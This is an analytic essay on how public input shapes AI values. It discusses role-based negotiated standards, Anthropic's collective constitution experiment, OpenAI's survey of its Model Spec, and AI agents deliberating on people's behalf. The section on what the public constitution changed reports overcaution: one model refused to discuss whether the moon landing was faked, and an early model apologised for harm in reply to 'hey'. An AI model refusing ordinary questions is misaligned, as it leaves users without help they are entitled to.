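Engineers may also narrow the choice of values before anybody discusses principles. Gabriel questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that researchers can first work out how to align AI and then load whatever values society selects. Reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so it naturally suits utilitarianism. Rights are harder to guarantee because they must hold even when violating them would raise the total. Training on written principles, which has developed since Gabriel wrote in 2020, makes a right easier to state but doesn't ensure that the model respects it. If the public chose firm rights, the model could therefore follow that choice less reliably than if the public had chosen to maximise average satisfaction.

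### Standards negotiated for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, rather than one set of values for all AI, because people use AI for many purposes. They want everyone with a stake in a role to negotiate and agree on its standards. Their approach draws on contractualism, the view that rules are justified when the people they affect could agree to them. A general-purpose chatbot would follow the standards of a good assistant, which may differ from what its user wants at the moment.

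Narrower questions should be easier to agree on. Parents who disagree about religion might still agree that a tutoring system shouldn't write pupils' essays for them. The approach also gives people who never use the system a say in it. For example, a tool that helps landlords choose tenants would have to satisfy applicants as well as the landlords who pay for it.

The outcome of a negotiation depends heavily on what happens if the parties can't agree. Suppose landlords and applicants negotiate over whether the tool may consider an applicant's sexuality. If landlords can keep using the current tool in the meantime, they can wait, while the applicants need somewhere to live. If nobody may use a tool until both sides agree, the applicants have the stronger position. Whoever chooses this default therefore influences the result before the negotiation starts.

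Some of the people affected can't negotiate. Young children have a large stake in the advice a chatbot gives their parents, and people who will look for a flat next year don't yet know that they should take part. Representatives could speak for them, but somebody would have to appoint the representatives. It is also hard to say which role a general-purpose chatbot is playing when it acts as a tutor, a friend and a financial adviser in the same conversation. In practice, the developer decides these questions.

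### Deliberation and voting

Voting is a weaker standard than unanimous agreement. It gives each person an equal say, so the losers have some reason to accept the result. But different voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, as the discussion of Arrow's theorem showed, and a permanent minority can lose every time.

Supporters of deliberation want people to exchange reasons before they decide, so that good arguments can change minds. This suits questions about AI, on which many people haven't settled on a view. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that more people are willing to deliberate than observers usually assume. It also cites critics who point out that confident, high-status speakers tend to dominate, and that the benefit of including diverse people shrinks as problems get larger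 and more complex.

### When the participants hold harmful views

Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation among people with harmful values may end up endorsing those values. If most of the parents who set the standards for a parenting assistant believe in smacking, they may well allow it to recommend smacking. The procedure would then make the advice look better justified than if only one parent had asked for it. They propose fixing the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness in advance and letting people negotiate only within them.

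A contractualist can answer that a child, or an adult speaking for her interests, could reasonably reject such a standard, so the agreement would not be valid. This is a good answer if the test is what everyone *could* accept. But then somebody has to judge what an absent child could accept, and that person has much of the power that negotiation was supposed to share. A real negotiation avoids this by asking the people present, but it doesn't protect those who are absent or easily outvoted.

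Kazeev and Phan's proposal raises the problem of legitimacy. Even if a company chooses good limits, the people subject to them had no say, can't vote the company out and may not share its idea of what is good. For example, a private company that refuses to let a religious school adapt its own tutoring system exercises a kind of authority that people usually expect a government to justify.

Kazeev and Phan reply that a legitimate procedure can still produce a bad rule, as when majorities have excluded minorities. They add that the usual alternative, RLHF, isn't very democratic either, because it follows the preferences of whichever raters the annotation budget covered. A published list of limits at least gives people something to criticise. They recommend publishing the list in numbered versions, with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it.

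These are fair criticisms of standard practice, but they don't give developers the authority to impose limits. A right to challenge a limit is worth much less if the company that wrote the limit also judges the challenge. Kazeev and Phan say their plan needs no new institution because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the limits in practice. These can show that a model breaks a rule, but most people had no say in which rules are tested.

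### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues describe the process, which used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The 1,002 participants were broadly representative of American adults in age, gender, income and region. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

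The organisers made several choices before anybody voted. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI or read news about it, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused and irrelevant statements. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, basing seven on principles in Anthropic's own constitution for Claude. They also required participants to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one.

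The moderators kept 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted. They removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with ideas they considered irrelevant or impossible to carry out. They also removed a proposal to deny AI to people with a criminal record. The Collective Intelligence Project made these decisions alone, using criteria set in advance. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) says that reasonable people could disagree with the decisions.

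To choose among the remaining statements, the team sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns and calculated each statement's "group-aware consensus":

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here s is a statement, G is the set of groups, and P is the estimated share of group g that agrees with the statement. Multiplying the shares gives a low score to any statement that one group rejects, however popular it is with the others. The analysis produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other, and the lowest score that earned a place in the constitution was 0.723. Some hypothetical statements show how this works:

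| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 99% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 | No |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Yes |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right, because the second statement fails with almost the same overall support as the first. But the score protects only people who form a group of their own. In the third row, the 5% who disagree might be the only people the principle harms, but they are spread evenly between the groups, so their objection barely affects the score.

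The number of groups also affects whether a statement is included. If 90% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.73 with three, so it is included. With four groups it scores 0.66 and is left out, although support within each group is the same.

Anthropic's own constitution also determined the length of the public one. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's version and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. The team, rather than the participants, chose this cut-off, because their training method had worked with a constitution of that length.

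About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it shouldn't. The two groups agreed on most statements, and the process left out the ones they disagreed on. Anthropic gives two examples that didn't have enough support in both groups. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The public constitution therefore includes little about the conflict between individual preferences and collective welfare, which limits on personalisation have to settle.

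### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The answers of the model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, including disability and physical appearance. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained why scientists think the landing was real, whereas the other model refused to answer. On opinion surveys, its answers matched those of every American political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model's did, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

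These differences suggest that public input can affect a model's behaviour, but they don't show how closely the model followed the public's principles, which the team had no direct way to measure. The team also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

The weight that training gave to avoiding harm had a more obvious effect than the choice of constitution. Anthropic reports that early versions of both models were annoying because this weight was too high. One answered "hey" by apologising for its harmful previous responses. The researchers corrected the weight after asking people to evaluate the models. In effect, they decided how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and the public never voted on that question.

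Both were research models, so the experiment didn't directly change the Claude that customers used. Peter and Devlin, citing a 2024 Anthropic document, say the company adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models.

### OpenAI's survey of its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that compared public opinion with the Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four possible answers for each of 5 to 20 prompts about sensitive subjects.

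OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants never had to read. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed half the time, so 80% is good but leaves plenty of disagreement. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training.

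Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers, with help from a model, turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

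OpenAI had good reason not to adopt every popular change automatically. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, so they had no reason to think about the effects of a model giving similar answers to millions of people. For example, a person might prefer a persuasive political message written for her without wanting a campaign to send a different one to every voter. OpenAI says its reviewers considered such risks. But the reviewers also considered product changes already in progress, and they worked for the company whose products might become less popular under a stricter rule.

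OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public suggestions that apply to higher levels of the Model Spec's hierarchy, especially the platform level, which users can't override. Public opinion therefore has most influence over defaults that users can often change, and least over fixed limits. This protects a ban on helping with bomb-making from a careless majority, but it also protects any platform rule that reflects only the company's own values.

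OpenAI said that its next release of the Model Spec would include the changes it had adopted from the survey. The announcement contained no evidence that these changes altered the behaviour of a deployed model. A change to the text can reach users only after training, and OpenAI's models don't always follow the text.

### AI agents that deliberate for people

Few people have time to take part in every decision about AI. Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether AI agents could deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about a policy, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. After each round, another AI system drafts a policy that takes account of what the agents said.

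The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people had to write rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended as early as it could because the agents had already agreed. A vaguely worded policy was apparently enough to satisfy everyone, so the researchers switched to a task in which people couldn't all get what they wanted. The agents had to divide a budget between four priorities, including personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance.

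They measured a person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group decides on 25 for each, 20% of the budget is in the wrong place and the similarity is 80 points. Across 5,947 discussions, the researchers randomly varied each agent's instructions, its place in the speaking order and the model behind it:

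| What changed | Effect on influence |
|---|---|
| Instruction to write longer messages | More |
| Instruction to be more cooperative | Less |
| Stating the preferred budget in numbers | More |
| Exaggerating those numbers | More than giving no numbers, but less than stating them honestly |
| Speaking later in each round | More |
| Basing the agent on Claude Opus 5 | More than with any of the other four models |
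| Basing the agent on Mistral Large | Less than with any of the other four models |
| Instruction to use logic instead of stories and emotion | No significant effect |

Exaggeration did worse than honesty, which is encouraging because several of the voting rules discussed earlier reward strategic misreporting. But none of the factors that increased influence shows that a person has a better argument or more at stake. A participant who knew about them could tell her agent to be long-winded and stubborn. If everybody did the same, the advantage would mostly disappear and the discussion would be longer and less cooperative. The effect of the model is harder to justify, because people could gain influence by choosing, or paying for, a different agent.

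### How real participants judged their agents

In the preregistered part of the study, where the researchers had published their hypotheses in advance, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget. In the baseline, an AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the policy by itself. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and represented them in a discussion. In the third, called direct discussion, participants spoke for themselves.

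Participants rated direct discussion highest, at 7.6 out of 10, followed by agents at 6.9 and the baseline at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the baseline and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The remaining difference in fairness was not statistically significant.

The 68% matches the results of a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. By the same calculation, agents recovered less of the gap on the study's other two measures of satisfaction, about 58% when participants compared the three processes at the end and about 40% in the ratings they gave during each one. The gaps were also modest, with direct discussion scoring 0.38 standard deviations above the baseline on the questionnaire.

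"Direct" participation here meant one person talking to four AI agents that played other people. The study therefore doesn't show that agents come close to a citizens' assembly, in which people meet and argue with each other. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the agents. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, half the participants preferred that and half preferred agents.

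Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents rated representation more favourably relative to direct discussion, which would encourage a company to offer stubborn agents. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate the system. The fairness ratings don't show that this worry is unfounded, because participants couldn't easily see how much influence each agent had gained from the order of speaking or the choice of model. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage either.

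People represented by an agent also had less opportunity to change their minds. Their preferred budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. The difference is small, but hearing other people's reasons is one of the main benefits of deliberation, and people miss most of those reasons when an agent takes part for them.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss matters involving private information that a company or government couldn't show to the public. That would give people a say where they now have none, but they couldn't check whether their agent had argued well or why it had compromised. The researchers recommend using agents to add to human participation, not replace it. The budgets in the experiment were exercises, so the study didn't change any deployed model.

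### Whether participation shares power

Peter and Devlin classify Anthropic's experiment and several similar projects as consultation, in which participants give opinions but have no power over the final model. They also repeat a warning about "participation-washing", in which a company looks inclusive while giving the people it consults no real influence. Their main example of how little consultation can achieve is the single principle that Anthropic adopted.

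This criticism applies even if everyone acted in good faith. Anthropic acknowledged that developers have an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values, and published its data and the judgements it had made. OpenAI listed concerns about legitimacy among the limitations of its survey. But in both cases the company chose the participants and the questions, trained the models and decided what to do with the answers. Participants could have complained if the company had ignored the results, but they couldn't have made it use them.

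Mushkani distinguishes supplying data to a system from having "procedural standing", the ability to influence, challenge and revise decisions about it. In one of his cases, 12 people rated 60 places on 20 streets for inclusivity, and researchers then applied a model trained on their ratings to about 45,000 street images. A resident elsewhere in the city might dispute the score for her street, but she had no say in what "inclusive" meant. He also draws on Ovadya and colleagues (2025), who distinguish public input that only advises from processes that bind the developer, start new proposals or change how decisions are made. Processes that change how decisions are made partly answer the regress, because although the organisers still choose the first voters and the first questions, participants can change both the next time.

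Peter and Devlin want to decentralise alignment so that communities can shape models for particular uses. Public weights make this easier because a community can adapt a model without the developer's permission. Decentralisation could give people much more control over a tool that mainly affects them, but it doesn't settle who should protect outsiders, or members whom the majority mistreats. A town that controls its own model can use it against a minority just as a company can, and fewer people may be watching the town.

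The need for technical skill also limits how far power can spread. Anthropic reports that its team wasn't sure it could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. A community with a good constitution but no such help would still depend on a developer to train a model on it. The developer could limit its own power without giving away its technology. It could promise in advance to train on whatever principles a public process produced within agreed legal bounds, let an independent body check the result, and let participants choose who runs the next round.
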